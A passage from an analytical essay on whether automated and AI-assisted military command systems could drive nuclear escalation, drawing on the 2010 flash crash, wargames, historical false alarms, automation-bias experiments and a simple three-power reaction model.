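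People have reacted both strongly and weakly without AI. Missteps and miscommunications brought China and the Soviet Union to the edge of nuclear war in 1969, according to RAND's *How to Manage Escalation with Nuclear Adversaries Like China* (2024). In October 1973, during the Arab-Israeli war, the United States raised the alert of its forces worldwide. *We All Lost the Cold War* (1994), by Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein, describes how Soviet leaders decided not to respond with an alert of their own, which in the model's terms is a reaction strength close to zero.

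Real reaction strengths also change during a crisis. They may fall as nuclear war comes closer and leaders fear it more, or rise if leaders begin to think they will lose their weapons by waiting. The model can't show which effect is stronger.

### The crash of 6 May 2010

The best-documented case of automated systems driving each other out of control happened on the American stock market. Two regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), reconstructed it in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010).

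Investors were already nervous about Greek debt that afternoon. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company, which the press identified as Waddell & Reed, started a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. E-Minis are futures on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, and the fund was selling them to protect itself against a fall in share prices. The program aimed to sell 9% of the market's trading volume over the previous minute, with no limits on price or time.

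High-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, absorbed the first wave of selling for about nine minutes, according to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*. Then they began to sell what they had bought. Their sales raised the trading volume, which made the fund's program sell faster. *Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash* (2010) attributes the crash to this loop. High volume normally means there are plenty of buyers, but much of this volume came from fast traders passing the same contracts back and forth.

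The E-Mini lost more than 5% in about four and a half minutes, and the Dow Jones index of leading shares fell nearly 1,000 points in minutes. CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) called the Dow's fall the largest one-day drop on record, which is true only in points, since the crash of October 1987 took more than a fifth off the index.

At 2:45:28 p.m. an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, where E-Minis trade, paused trading for five seconds, though traders could still change their orders. According to the regulators' findings, quoted in Mother Jones (2010), the pressure to sell eased, more buyers appeared, and prices stabilised when trading resumed. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that the fund's program kept selling into a rising market until 2:51. Individual shares went through a second crisis,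 in which some sold for a cent, but most prices had recovered by about 3 p.m.

The role of the fast traders is still in dispute. In the first version of their study, from 2010, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues concluded that these firms did not trigger the crash, but that their response to the heavy selling made the market more volatile. The 2017 journal version, *The Flash Crash*, emphasised in its abstract that the most active fast traders had not changed their pattern of trading as prices fell. The two findings are compatible, because a firm can follow its usual rules and still do harm when conditions are unusual. Scott O'Malia, a CFTC commissioner, made this point about the whole episode when he said that "the algorithms operated as programmed", according to Opalesque.

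In 2015 American prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a trader working from London, with placing large sell orders that he intended to cancel, in order to push prices down. They said he had contributed to the 2010 flash crash. He pleaded guilty to fraud and to this practice, called spoofing, though many economists doubt that his orders had much effect that day. Similarly, someone who knows how an automated military system responds to a signal can fake the signal to trigger that response.

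### The flash war argument

Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, makes his fullest comparison between war and automated stock trading in *Army of None* (2018). He argues that if faster reactions win battles, each military has a reason to let machines act without human approval, at least in cyberspace and missile defence. Each also keeps its software secret, so neither can find out beforehand how the two sides' programs will interact. In a crisis, the programs may exchange several moves before an officer understands the first one. Stock exchanges halt trading when this happens, Scharre notes, but war has no equivalent authority to pause the fighting.

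*Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (Jürgen Altmann and Frank Sauer, 2017) describes two hostile swarms of armed drones patrolling so close together that an attack by either would arrive within seconds. A swarm that waits for a human to confirm an attack may not survive long enough to respond, so its designers program it to evade or strike back at the first sign of one. Sunlight glinting off a wing might then look enough like a rocket's flame to trigger it. This is Schelling's burglar problem without the time for reflection. It assumes less than Scharre's argument, because the swarms' closeness and the advantage of firing first create the danger even if each swarm behaves exactly as its designers expect.

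The US National Security Commission on AI raised these worries in its 2021 final report, where it warned about untested interactions between opposing systems. Such interactions are hard to test. The Pentagon can run American software against a simulated Chinese opponent, but American engineers have to guess how that opponent would behave. The Commission opposed a global ban on autonomous weapons and thought well-tested ones could be used lawfully, so its warning carries more weight than one from a group campaigning against them.

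All these versions concern weapons that act without human approval, but staff officers and their software could also produce a slower escalation. *Algorithmic Stability*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, mentions a worry that defence planners could rely on brittle recommendations from software they cannot inspect. *The Machine Beneath*, by three American officers (Price, Walker and Wiley, 2018), describes a fictional war of this kind, in which neither side's AI can authorise an attack.

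In one fictional scenario, a Vietnamese fishing vessel collides with a Chinese ship in the South China Sea at 4:35 one morning and sinks it. China's AI command system, which can start certain non-lethal preparations by itself, activates logistics networks and moves satellites. Twelve minutes after the collision, the American system reports these preparations. Officials in Hawaii and Washington begin to discuss them, which increases traffic on American command links, and the Chinese system detects the increase at 5:05. The American system recommends a show of force to deter China, and American leaders order one at 5:15. The Chinese system classifies this as preparation for a strike and recommends striking first. Chinese leaders agree at 5:20, and an hour later a limited nuclear exchange has killed millions.

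The detail about the command links is the most convincing part of the story. American leaders add to the alarm just by holding a meeting, because the Chinese system can detect the traffic but not what anyone says. It is less convincing that Chinese leaders authorise a war 15 minutes after their first warning, on a system's advice. China may require a collective decision for nuclear use, and its leaders would probably want at least as much discussion before attacking several countries at once. The officers also chose every reaction in their story, so it isn't evidence of how strongly real leaders would react.

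### RAND's wargame of 2020

RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020) describes a wargame in which China was the dominant power in East Asia, and the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to balance against it. All of them had large numbers of autonomous systems, which existed only in the scenario. People played the countries, choosing how to react and how much freedom to give their machines. Yuna Wong, the lead author, explains in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020) that her team wanted to find out whether decisions at machine speed would lead to equally fast escalation. Later simulations have used real language models as players.

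The Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese institute, gives a move-by-move account. China announced that it would impose its will on the region. The United States used a cyberattack to cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from Laoshi, China's central AI decision-support system. This had little effect because the carrier was not very modern. The Americans and Japanese then held a large exercise around the Senkaku Islands, which Japan controls and China claims, with their ships' missile defences set to fully autonomous. China watched the exercise but took no other action.

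Laoshi then sent a single destroyer to blockade a single Japanese port. The Americans could see no point in the move, and the blockade failed. China turned to submarine warfare against shipping and sank an unmanned Japanese cargo ship. When the allies sent submarine hunters, China shot down their unmanned aircraft. The allies then sank a crewed Chinese submarine, causing the first deaths. Wong recalls that "it was a different game after that". China launched a full-scale missile attack on the allied fleets, which withdrew. When the game ended, China claimed victory, and the Americans said they would have considered attacking its carriers next.

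RAND concluded that the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation in the game. The foundation's account contains less evidence of speed than of confusion over what the machines were doing and a willingness to destroy unmanned vehicles. China may have thought that attacking unmanned ships and aircraft kept the risk low, but the allies had reached their limit and chose to sink a crewed submarine. Nothing in the account suggests that they lacked time to think about it.

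RAND also found that the mix of people and machines affects how a fight escalates. When people make the decisions and machines do most of the fighting, as on the allied side, mistakes kill fewer people and officers can pause before responding. China had the reverse, with AI directing many of the moves and people crewing the submarines. The allied arrangement was safer but left China with the initiative, so a government that puts safety first may be at a disadvantage in battle. Players also changed the autonomy settings of their weapons to show resolve. A real government that did this would remove its officers' chance to intervene just as the crisis became dangerous.

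The wargame only partly supports the claim about escalation. It was exploratory and conventional, and no player used a nuclear weapon. Players also let some provocations pass. The cyberattack on the carrier and the autonomous missile defences did not start a spiral of escalation, but the loss of unmanned aircraft led to deaths. The strength of the players' reactions seems to have varied from move to move rather than risen steadily.

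### How far war resembles a market

Most military forces move far more slowly than share prices. In the four and a half minutes of the E-Mini's steepest fall, a destroyer at 30 knots would cover about four kilometres, and it would need about two days to sail from Guam to Taiwan. Even an intercontinental missile takes around half an hour to reach its target. If two command networks drove each other to move ships and load warheads, leaders would have hours or days to telephone each other. That delay is the strongest reason to doubt that two whole militaries could escalate out of control the way the E-Mini crashed.

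The exceptions are cyberattacks, jamming, missile defence and drones fighting at close range, where machines can respond to each other in seconds. A fast exchange in the first few minutes could kill sailors or blind a warning satellite, and leaders would then have to decide under pressure how to respond. The flash war argument is most plausible here, as an account of how a crisis could get much worse before leaders begin making those slower decisions.

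Rival command networks also lack a shared source of data like an exchange. Traders in the E-Mini saw the same prices at almost the same moment, so their programs could all react to one signal. Command networks detect each other's moves through clouds, jamming and deception, often with a delay. Many moves will go unnoticed or be detected too late to matter, which makes an instant chain reaction less likely, but the moves that do get through are more likely to be misread. Regulators could reconstruct the crash of 6 May from the exchange's data, but two militaries that disagree about who fired first have no shared record to consult.

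Bargain hunters can also help stop a market crash, because they expect to profit by buying once prices have fallen far enough. War has no equivalent buyers, but governments want to survive, and each cares far more about the overall outcome than a trading firm cares about the market index. They should therefore react less strongly as nuclear war approaches, provided they still believe that restraint will let them survive.

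War is more dangerous than a market because no outside authority can halt the United States and China together. The Chicago exchange paused every trader at once, so nobody lost anything by stopping. Either country could program its own systems to halt at a set point until a person approves, an arrangement known as an escalation tripwire, but a side that stops alone is exposed if the other carries on. Some weapons may also be impossible to recall. The Belfer Center's *The Autonomous Arsenal in Defense of Taiwan* argues that defending the island requires fully autonomous systems that can complete their missions where jamming makes communication impossible. If both governments agreed to a ceasefire, the order to stop might not reach those weapons.

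## How an error in one network spreads to the others

The American, Russian and Chinese command networks share no data link, so a mistake in one cannot pass directly into another. If an American warning screen wrongly showed 200 missiles, Russian officers would never see the screen, but they might well see American bombers starting their engines in response. Whether an error spreads therefore depends on what people and machines visibly do about it, and on how the first side interprets the rival's response.

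### Four kinds of error

A false detection is a report of a missile that does not exist. In 1960, for example, an American warning radar in Greenland picked up echoes from the moon and reported a missile attack, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). A rival can see only the precautions that follow such an error.

When officers misread a rival's intent, they mistake the purpose of an object that their sensors have identified correctly. The rival knows what it did and why, so it could clear up the mistake if it found out in time.

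A language model may fabricate a report of something nobody observed by inventing a detail while summarising intelligence, or an adversary may plant one. Shanahan expects adversaries to try deepfake recordings of leaders and disinformation tailored to a country's warning indicators. An adversary knows that a report it planted is false, but if a model made the report up, probably nobody knows, and analysts have no sensor reading to check it against.

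Finally, software can make a bad recommendation from sound data, such as advising a government to disperse its missile launchers when waiting would be safer. The rival sees the dispersal clearly, but it looks like deliberate policy, so the error would be hard for outsiders to correct.

### What an alarm is worth

How seriously to take an alarm depends on how likely an attack was before it sounded, which statisticians call the prior probability. Nobody outside the warning services knows the real numbers, but suppose for illustration that the chance of an attack at a given moment is 1 in 100,000, and that a sensor detects 99% of attacks but gives a false alarm 0.1% of the time when there is no attack.

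In 10 million such moments, about 100 would contain an attack, and the sensor would detect 99 of them. It would also raise about 10,000 false alarms in the other moments. An alarm would therefore be real in 99 of roughly 10,100 cases, or about 1% of the time.

A second, independent sensor confirms 98 of the 99 real attacks but only about 10 of the 10,000 false alarms, so the chance that an attack is real when both sensors report one rises to about 91%. But if the same fault sets off both sensors, the second repeats every false alarm from the first, and the chance stays near 1%. A single fault that misleads several sensors or systems at once is called a common-cause error, and it means that their agreement is not evidence of an attack.

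In a crisis an attack is more likely to begin with. The last column of the table uses a prior of 1 in 1,000.

| Evidence | Chance of attack, prior 1 in 100,000 | Chance of attack, prior 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| One alarm | 1% | 50% |
| Two alarms, fully independent | 91% | 99.9% |
| Two alarms, a tenth of false alarms shared | 9% | 91% |
| Two alarms, one fault behind both | 1% | 50% |

The third row is the most worrying in practice. When one sensor gives a false alarm, the other stays silent nine times out of ten, so the two would look independent in most tests. But if both sounded an alarm in peacetime, the chance of a real attack would be only 9%, and an officer who assumed the sensors were independent would believe it was 91%.

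American procedure once counted the prior expectation of an attack as if it were another alarm. *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) quotes the nuclear analyst Bruce Blair on the rules at NORAD, the joint US-Canadian command that assesses missile warnings. NORAD gave equal weight to infrared satellites, ground radars and strategic intelligence, meaning its general estimate of how likely an attack was at the time. Positive indications from any two justified a high-confidence warning, so an alarm from one sensor could be enough if political tension already made an attack seem likely.

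NORAD also worried that an unexplained sensor failure in a crisis might be sabotage or jamming, so it counted such a failure as a sign of attack. According to the appendix by Barrett and colleagues, a positive indication from a single sensor system would then be enough for high confidence that an attack was under way. These rules date from the Cold War, and the current ones are secret. If similar rules survive, they make conventional strikes on warning radars more dangerous.

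### The alarm that comes back

In an example with two countries, Country A's computers falsely show incoming missiles. A's officers have doubts, but they disperse some bombers in case the warning is real. Country B's satellites correctly detect the dispersal, so B raises its own alert level and moves missile launchers out of their garrisons. A's satellites then correctly detect the launchers moving.

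A now has a false alarm and a true observation of B preparing its forces. If A's analysts count B's alert as an independent second alarm, their estimate of the chance that B is planning an attack rises from 1% to 91%. The estimate should hardly change, because B would probably have raised its alert after seeing A's bombers scatter, whether or not it was planning an attack. If B would do so nine times out of ten in either case, its alert is not evidence of a planned attack.

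B has made no mistake here, and A has made only one false detection, but A has then wrongly counted B's alert as confirmation of it. That error stands whether or not the two alerts keep growing, which depends on how strongly each side reacts. A could also count a third country's report of B's alert as further confirmation.

In principle, A can avoid this by recording when its own forces moved and asking how B would have responded if it were not planning an attack. This is hard in a large organisation, because the analysts who watch B's launchers may not know what A's bombers did an hour earlier. Software that merged every report into one picture could help if it kept track of the order of events, but it could make things worse if it presented B's alert as fresh evidence of a planned attack.

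People noticed the danger long before AI. According to the National Security Archive, journalists asked the Pentagon after the false alarms of June 1980 whether Soviet duty officers might see an American alert and start a "chain reaction". An unnamed official would not rule it out, and said he hoped Soviet safeguards were as good as American ones.

No false alarm is known to have spread from one country's network to a rival's and back, although Able Archer 83 went part of the way when a simulated alert drew a real Soviet response. This is probably largely because officers usually dismissed false alarms within minutes, before a rival could detect the response, interpret it and move its own forces. But precautions can outlast the alarm. On 3 June 1980 the US Pacific Command's airborne command post took off after officers had judged the warning false, and it stayed up for several hours. If AI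 lets a rival notice such a flight within a minute or two, it will remove some of the delay that has kept false alarms from spreading.

### 1979, 1980, 1983 and 1995

On 9 November 1979, test software that simulated a Soviet attack got into NORAD's live warning display. The display showed a mass attack with more than 200 submarine-launched missiles, which could have left 15 minutes or less before the first impacts. Ten fighters took off, as did the president's airborne command post, though he was not on board. Odom's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979), a White House memo, passed on Defence Secretary Harold Brown's explanation to President Carter.

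The alarm was stopped because other headquarters received data directly from the sensors. In Brown's account, officers at Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon spotted anomalies within 60 seconds. The satellites and radars were working normally and showed no attack. An emergency conference judged the warning false in under six minutes. According to the headline of a later National Security Archive collection, however, NORAD had concluded eight minutes after the warning that an "Attack was underway". The two versions are hard to reconcile, and Brown was writing partly to reassure.

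Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, famously recalled being a minute from waking the president when he learned by phone that the reported attack was not real. Notes made at the time, published in 2020, raise doubts that the call happened. He may have confused two separate false alarms.

Brown told Carter that new rules for the test computer had made a repeat impossible. Seven months later a different fault produced the same kind of alarm. NORAD's computers routinely sent other headquarters messages reporting zero missiles, and on 3 June 1980 they began replacing some of the zeros with 2s. The messages reported 2 submarine-launched missiles and then 200, which again would have left at most about 15 minutes. Bomber crews started their engines. Officers called off the alert because the sensors themselves showed nothing unusual.

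The fault came back on 6 June, and some crews started their engines again, according to the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980). The Pentagon blamed a 46-cent computer chip, although NORAD could not make it fail again in later tests.

In September 1983, Soviet warning satellites mistook sunlight reflecting off high clouds for the exhaust of American missiles, and reported first one launch and then four more. Missiles would have taken half an hour to arrive, and Stanislav Petrov had only minutes of that time to tell his superiors whether to believe the report. He thought a real attack would involve far more than five missiles, and he distrusted the new satellite system. Soviet radars then failed to confirm the launches.

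In January 1995 Russian radars detected a large rocket rising from Norway. It was carrying instruments to study the northern lights. Norway had announced the launch, but the notice had not reached the radar crews, who thought the rocket might be a Trident missile from an American submarine. Such a missile could have reached Russia in roughly ten minutes. The warning went up to President Boris Yeltsin, and his nuclear briefcase was switched on. The alarm ended when officers saw that the rocket was not heading for Russia. Barrett and colleagues knew of no other case in which a warning system had led an American or Russian leader to consider immediate nuclear retaliation.

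### Safeguards or luck

One reading is that the safeguards worked, since every alarm ended without a launch and, in the American cases, the system did more or less what its designers intended. *The Hazards of Operations Involving Nuclear Weapons during the Cold War* concludes that none of the false alarms it discusses posed a large danger of accidental nuclear war. Brown found the 1979 alarm reassuring because the system had corrected its errors before they could cascade.

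Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, argued that officials blamed the false alarms on cheap chips and individual mistakes to avoid admitting deeper faults in the design. Before the 1979 alarm, NORAD had asked for a separate testing computer that might have prevented it, but was turned down for lack of money. Congress's auditors, the GAO, testified in 1985 that American forces "came uncomfortably close to premature reactions" in these incidents. By then the repairs had cost over $16 million, but GAO's *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System* reports that false events had not stopped.

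Odom passed on to the president the conclusion that the system had been vindicated, but he was sceptical of the system himself. In the autumn of 1979 he argued against launching missiles in response to electronic warnings because the systems were "just not good enough", according to the National Security Archive.

The American false alarms are better evidence that safeguards work than the Soviet one. In 1979 and 1980, the computers that processed and passed on the warnings were at fault, and several headquarters could check those warnings against raw data from independent sensors. This check was well designed and would probably have worked with different officers on duty. The outcome in 1983 depended more on Petrov. The lack of radar confirmation might have stopped the alarm anyway, but only if senior officers had been willing to wait for radar data.

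All four alarms also happened in peacetime, so they are weak evidence about a war over Taiwan, when a rival's forces really would be moving.

### Two models of accidental war

*Accidental Nuclear War* (Wallace, Crissey and Sennott, 1986) modelled the steps from a warning to a launch during a crisis. It found that a country would have almost no time to tell a false alarm from a real one unless it adopted launch on warning. The paper then assumed that both superpowers would do so, and used NORAD's data on past false alarms. It estimated that a lengthy crisis would have about a 50% chance of producing a false alarm severe enough to trigger an attack.

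Barrett and colleagues built on that work to estimate an annual risk for the United States and Russia. They started with how often NORAD called its lowest-level conference about a possible missile, which was 43 to 255 times a year between 1977 and 1983. At those rates, a 30-day crisis would bring 4 to 21 of these conferences on the American side alone. More serious conferences, for warnings partly confirmed by a second kind of sensor, happened zero or two times a year.

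In one model of nuclear war between the United States and Russia, a warning leads to war only if officers fail to dismiss it in time and a leader decides to launch. The model assumes that serious crises occur about once in 50 years and last 13 to 30 days. In calm periods, both countries require confirmation from both satellites and radars, but in a crisis they accept either. Accepting one type of sensor raises the most likely time Russia's leaders have to respond to land-based missiles from 11 minutes to 16. For missiles from nearby submarines, the most likely decision time is effectively zero when both types are required.

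In the main version, the mean estimate was a 2% chance per year of a nuclear launch in response to a false alarm, with a median of 0.9% and a 90% range of 0.02% to 7%. If leaders would never believe such an alarm outside a crisis, the mean fell to 1% and the median to 0.3%.

The least reliable estimate is the chance that a leader would launch. No leader ever has, so Barrett and colleagues used a standard formula for events that have not yet happened. Applied to a single case with no launch, such as 1995, the formula gives an average probability of one in three. That figure reflects the lack of data and is very weak evidence of what a president would do. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that some of their inputs are probably too high and that the model leaves out many ways a war could start.

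We cannot settle this from history either. If the risk of such a war were 2% a year, the chance of getting through the 37 years studied without one would still be about 47%. At 0.3% a year, it would be about 89%. A long peace could therefore result from good safeguards or from moderately good luck.

Both models cover false alarms in one country at a time. Barrett and colleagues add the American and Russian risks together and treat false alarms as random events that do not cause each other. Neither model includes the case in which a rival reacts to a false alarm and its reaction seems to confirm the alarm, so they are not evidence for or against the claim that errors spread. If errors do spread this way, both models underestimate the risk.

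### Will officers still doubt the machine?

In 1979, 1980 and 1983 people refused to believe a computer. Automation bias could make that less likely. In 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy jet that the system had misidentified as missiles, killing three airmen. But people can also be wrong to overrule a machine. When the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, its combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian and the crew rejected that, according to Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*

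Their experiment is one of the few to test automation bias on future officers. In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then received advice said to come from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random. Horowitz and Kahn had already run the test on 9,000 adults in nine countries for *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023). The new study compared the cadets with 702 of those adults of similar age and education.

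In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer by eye, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials and the public in 9.0%. These are shares of all trials with AI advice, including those in which the AI was right. For trials with wrong advice only, Kahn and colleagues estimate rates of 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public, after adjusting for differences between the groups.

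The study also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials. That figure is a doubtful measure of distrust. The number of trials roughly matches a count of every easy round with AI advice, so it probably includes many in which people had nothing to change because their first answer already matched the advice.

The result is mildly encouraging because it suggests that military training may well make people more careful with AI, though the cadets were also better at the task, scoring 77% during practice against 52% for the public. But identifying an aircraft for a little course credit is very different from assessing a missile attack. The experiment also couldn't test whether people miss a danger because a machine gives no warning.

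Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when they were told that the adviser had undergone extensive testing, even though its advice was no more reliable. Any AI in a warning centre would come with the same assurance. Kahn and colleagues also cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more errors of this kind when automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. NORAD's staff in the late 1970s had every reason to be suspicious because they saw dozens of false indications a year, whereas officers with an excellent system might go years without seeing one.

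### When better AI helps

However, AI could prevent many of these alarms. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes machine-learning software that Northrop Grumman was developing for the US Space Force to reduce false missile tracks by using an object's speed, shape and altitude. AI could also compare a suspected launch with the infrared signatures of known missiles, or detect a malfunctioning sensor.

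This argument is probably right for some errors. A program that had learned what sunlight on clouds looks like might have dismissed the 1983 alarm. AI would have helped less in the other cases. The false attack of 1979 came from software designed to imitate a real one, so a program looking for signs of an attack would have found them. NORAD dealt with the garbled messages of 1980 by adding better error checking, without AI. In 1995 the radar detected a real rocket, and the problem was that the crews had not received Norway's notice of the launch.

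Suppose AI cuts a sensor's false-alarm rate tenfold, from 0.1% to 0.01%. In the earlier illustration, the 10,000 false alarms in 10 million moments fall to 1,000, which also gives a rival fewer needless alerts to see. But each remaining alarm is more convincing. With the crisis prior, a single alarm now means a 91% chance of attack, so leaders may be tempted to act without waiting for a second sensor. They would then be worse off than if they had relied on two independent sensors of the old kind. Those would both give a false alarm at the same moment about 10 times in 10 million, while the improved sensor alone would give 1,000 false alarms.

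Shared software can cancel the gain even if leaders do wait. Suppose that the improved AI makes each sensor's false alarms ten times rarer, but a tenth of the remaining mistakes affect both sensors at once because the same model processes their data. The new pair would then give about 100 false double alarms, compared with 10 for the old pair. To do no worse than the old pair, the new sensors could share no more than about 1 in 100 of their mistakes.

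Nobody outside the warning services can say whether real systems would meet that standard, but there are reasons to doubt it. Engineers have no recordings of a real nuclear attack, so they must train their models on missile tests and simulations. Two models trained on the same simulations may well have the same blind spots, even if one uses radar data and the other infrared. A system that merged all the data before showing it to anyone could also remove the separate feeds that exposed the error in 1979.

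A common-cause error can affect networks in two countries even if no alert passes between them. If American and Chinese analysts relied on the same commercial satellite images, or on language models trained on much the same text, one forged image could mislead both. Each government might then take the other's reaction as proof that the image was genuine.

Deliberate deception is the hardest case for the optimistic argument, because a low rate of accidental false alarms in testing offers no protection against someone who searches for an input that fools the model. A nuclear rival has little reason to fake its own attack, since that could bring real missiles in return. But it might fake a dispersal of its forces or jam a radar to gain an advantage in a conventional battle, and a terrorist group or a third government might want the two countries to fight.

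## What a third nuclear power changes

Two command networks that monitor each other form a single loop. If the United States and China react only to each other, a disturbance can just go back and forth between them. Adding Russia lets each country react to either of the others, which raises the number of directions in which a disturbance can pass from two to six, and the number of closed loops from one to five. Three of these loops link a pair of countries. The other two link all three, so a disturbance can also travel from Washington to Moscow to Beijing and back to Washington, or in the reverse order.

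More loops give an alarm more ways to return to the country that started it, but it won't necessarily come back larger. There is little research on this, because most published work on AI and escalation covers two sides. Barrett and colleagues estimated the false-alarm risk for the United States and Russia only. The war story by three American officers sets the United States against China, and RAND's 2020 wargame had several countries but only two camps. The Irregular Warfare Center points out that analysts of nuclear stability considered only Washington and Moscow for four decades. Writers on three-power deterrence rarely discuss AI. The claim that a third network makes matters worse therefore rests mostly on reasoning, with a little historical evidence.

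### The reaction model with three sides

Suppose that all three countries have a reaction strength of 0.6, and that each responds to the sum of its two rivals' latest rises. The numbers are illustrative, as they were for two countries. The United States raises its alert level by 1 unit. Russia and China each respond with a rise of 0.6, for a total of 1.2. The United States responds to both with a rise of 0.72, while Russia and China respond to each other with rises of 0.36 each. The rises total 1.44 in this round and 1.73 in the next. With only two countries and the same reaction strength, the rise had shrunk to 0.22 by that round.

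Every rise now provokes two responses instead of one, so the total grows whenever twice the reaction strength exceeds 1. The threshold is therefore 0.5, half of what it was between two countries. Two governments whose reactions to each other were safely moderate can end up in a spiral when a third starts reacting too, even if nobody becomes more aggressive.

If Russia and China react only to the United States, the result changes and the disturbance fades. An American rise of 1 still draws 0.6 from each of them, and the United States still responds with 0.72, but its next rises are 0.52 and 0.37. The threshold here is about 0.71, where twice the square of the reaction strength equals 1. The rises on all sides still add up to about 7.9 units, compared with 2.5 between two countries.

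| Who reacts to whom | Threshold | What happens at 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Two countries | 1 | Fades |
| Three countries, each adding up both rivals' rises | 0.5 | Grows by a fifth each round |
| Three countries, with Russia and China ignoring each other | 0.71 | Fades |
| Three countries, each reacting only to the larger rise | 1 | Fades |

The bottom row shows how much the result depends on assuming that governments add their rivals' moves together. A government might instead respond only to whichever rival looks more threatening at the time, in which case the third country would not change the threshold. Nobody has measured which is closer to how real staffs behave. Software that merges all hostile activity into one threat score would push a country towards adding, so AI could affect escalation even without speeding anything up.

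One restrained country can also hold back the other two. If the United States and Russia stay at 0.6 and react to everything, the disturbance still fades as long as China's reaction strength is below one third. China's traditional posture of absorbing an attack before retaliating probably kept its reaction strength low. In the model, China's move towards launching on warning could also destabilise a crisis between the United States and Russia, although it is usually discussed as a problem between China and the United States.

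Alignment matters as much as the number of countries. *Optimal Deterrence* (Acton 2025) describes Russia and China as growing closer under what they call a "no limits" partnership. Partners have less reason to fear each other's alerts, which suggests that the threshold of 0.71 applies. But if Russia raised its alert because China was under attack, that would also count as a reaction in the model, and the threshold would drop back towards 0.5. The triangle would therefore be safer if Moscow and Beijing were indifferent to each other, but might not be if they were allied. Their alignment could also change, since nuclear powers can switch partners quickly, as War on the Rocks observes.

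### Alerts and missiles meant for somebody else

When the United States disperses bombers to deter China, Russian satellites can also photograph them, and the same aircraft could attack Russia. An American commander therefore has few ways to use nuclear forces to signal to Beijing alone.

In October 1969, President Nixon secretly raised the readiness of American nuclear forces. According to Scott Sagan and Jeremi Suri in *The Madman Nuclear Alert* (2003), he wanted Soviet leaders to fear that he would do something drastic in Vietnam, so that they would press North Vietnam to make peace. But the Soviet Union and China were close to war that autumn, and China put its own forces on alert the same month because it feared a Soviet attack. Soviet officers who noticed the American activity could easily have connected it with China. No escalation followed, so the case shows how a signal about one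 crisis can be mistaken for a signal about another, but not that such a mistake leads to war.

Governments can misread a weapons build-up in the same way, but more slowly. If the United States enlarges its arsenal to deter Russia and China together, Acton expects each country to see this as an attempt to gain superiority over itself alone, and to build more weapons in response.

The problem is more urgent with American land-based missiles. They are in silos on the northern Great Plains, and the shortest path from there to China crosses the Arctic and then Siberia. If the United States fired some of them at Chinese targets, Russian satellites would detect the launches and Russian radars would see warheads coming over the Arctic towards Russian territory. A warhead coasts without power for most of its flight, so a computer can work out roughly where it will land after tracking it for a while.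 Russian officers could therefore learn that the target was China, but only after several minutes in which the evidence looked much like an attack on Russia. This delay matters because Barrett and colleagues put the most likely time for Russian leaders to respond to land-based missiles at 11 to 16 minutes.

The United States could avoid sending missiles over Russia by firing at China from submarines in the Pacific. It could also tell Moscow what it was doing, though Moscow might not believe it. The danger is greatest if American planners, or software that ranks options by how well they destroy a target, fail to account for how Russia might interpret the flight path.

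A third nuclear power also creates doubt about who attacked, which hardly exists between two enemies. Suppose the United States is fighting China and loses contact with a warning satellite after a cyberattack. China is the obvious suspect, but Russia also has the skill to do it and might expect China to get the blame. If analysts were 70% sure it was China, a retaliatory strike on China would have a 30% chance of hitting a country that hadn't carried out the cyberattack. If they wrongly blamed Russia, retaliation would bring Russia into the war.

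Hackers have already forged this kind of evidence. In February 2018 a cyberattack disrupted the computers of the Winter Olympics in South Korea, and traces in the code pointed to North Korea. About a month later the security company Kaspersky showed that the attackers had planted some of those traces, and in 2020 American prosecutors charged Russian military intelligence officers with the attack. Even an investigation as quick as Kaspersky's would take far too long in a nuclear crisis. AI might speed up the comparison of code, but if a model learns to recognise attackers by their habits, others could fool it by copying those habits.

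Missile launches are easier to attribute. Infrared satellites show where a missile was launched, which identifies its owner if it came from a silo. A launch at sea is harder to attribute, and China's submarines have added to the uncertainty. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) reports that American officials have privately said a Chinese submarine on near-continuous patrol may carry nuclear warheads. The launch location is still a strong clue, because China could keep its missile submarines in protected waters near its own coast, far from the Russian ones in the Sea of Okhotsk. A launch from the open Pacific would be hard to attribute if the satellites had stopped working.

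### Catalytic war

Cold War strategists worried that a third country might deliberately start a war between the two superpowers. Herman Kahn discussed this as "catalytic war" in *On Thermonuclear War* (1960). In its original form, someone would explode a bomb or fire a missile and leave the victim to blame the other superpower. This required a nuclear weapon and a way to deliver it unseen, so few could have tried.

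Spreading false information takes far fewer resources. Johnson argues that proxies and groups outside any government could use deepfakes, bots and fake news to make nuclear states overestimate a threat. In the hours after Indian strikes on 10 May 2025, during fighting with Pakistan, social media carried fabricated satellite images of destroyed airfields and AI-generated audio of a senior Pakistani commander declaring a nuclear alert, according to the Irregular Warfare Center. The Center thinks such disinformation could easily have prolonged the conflict.

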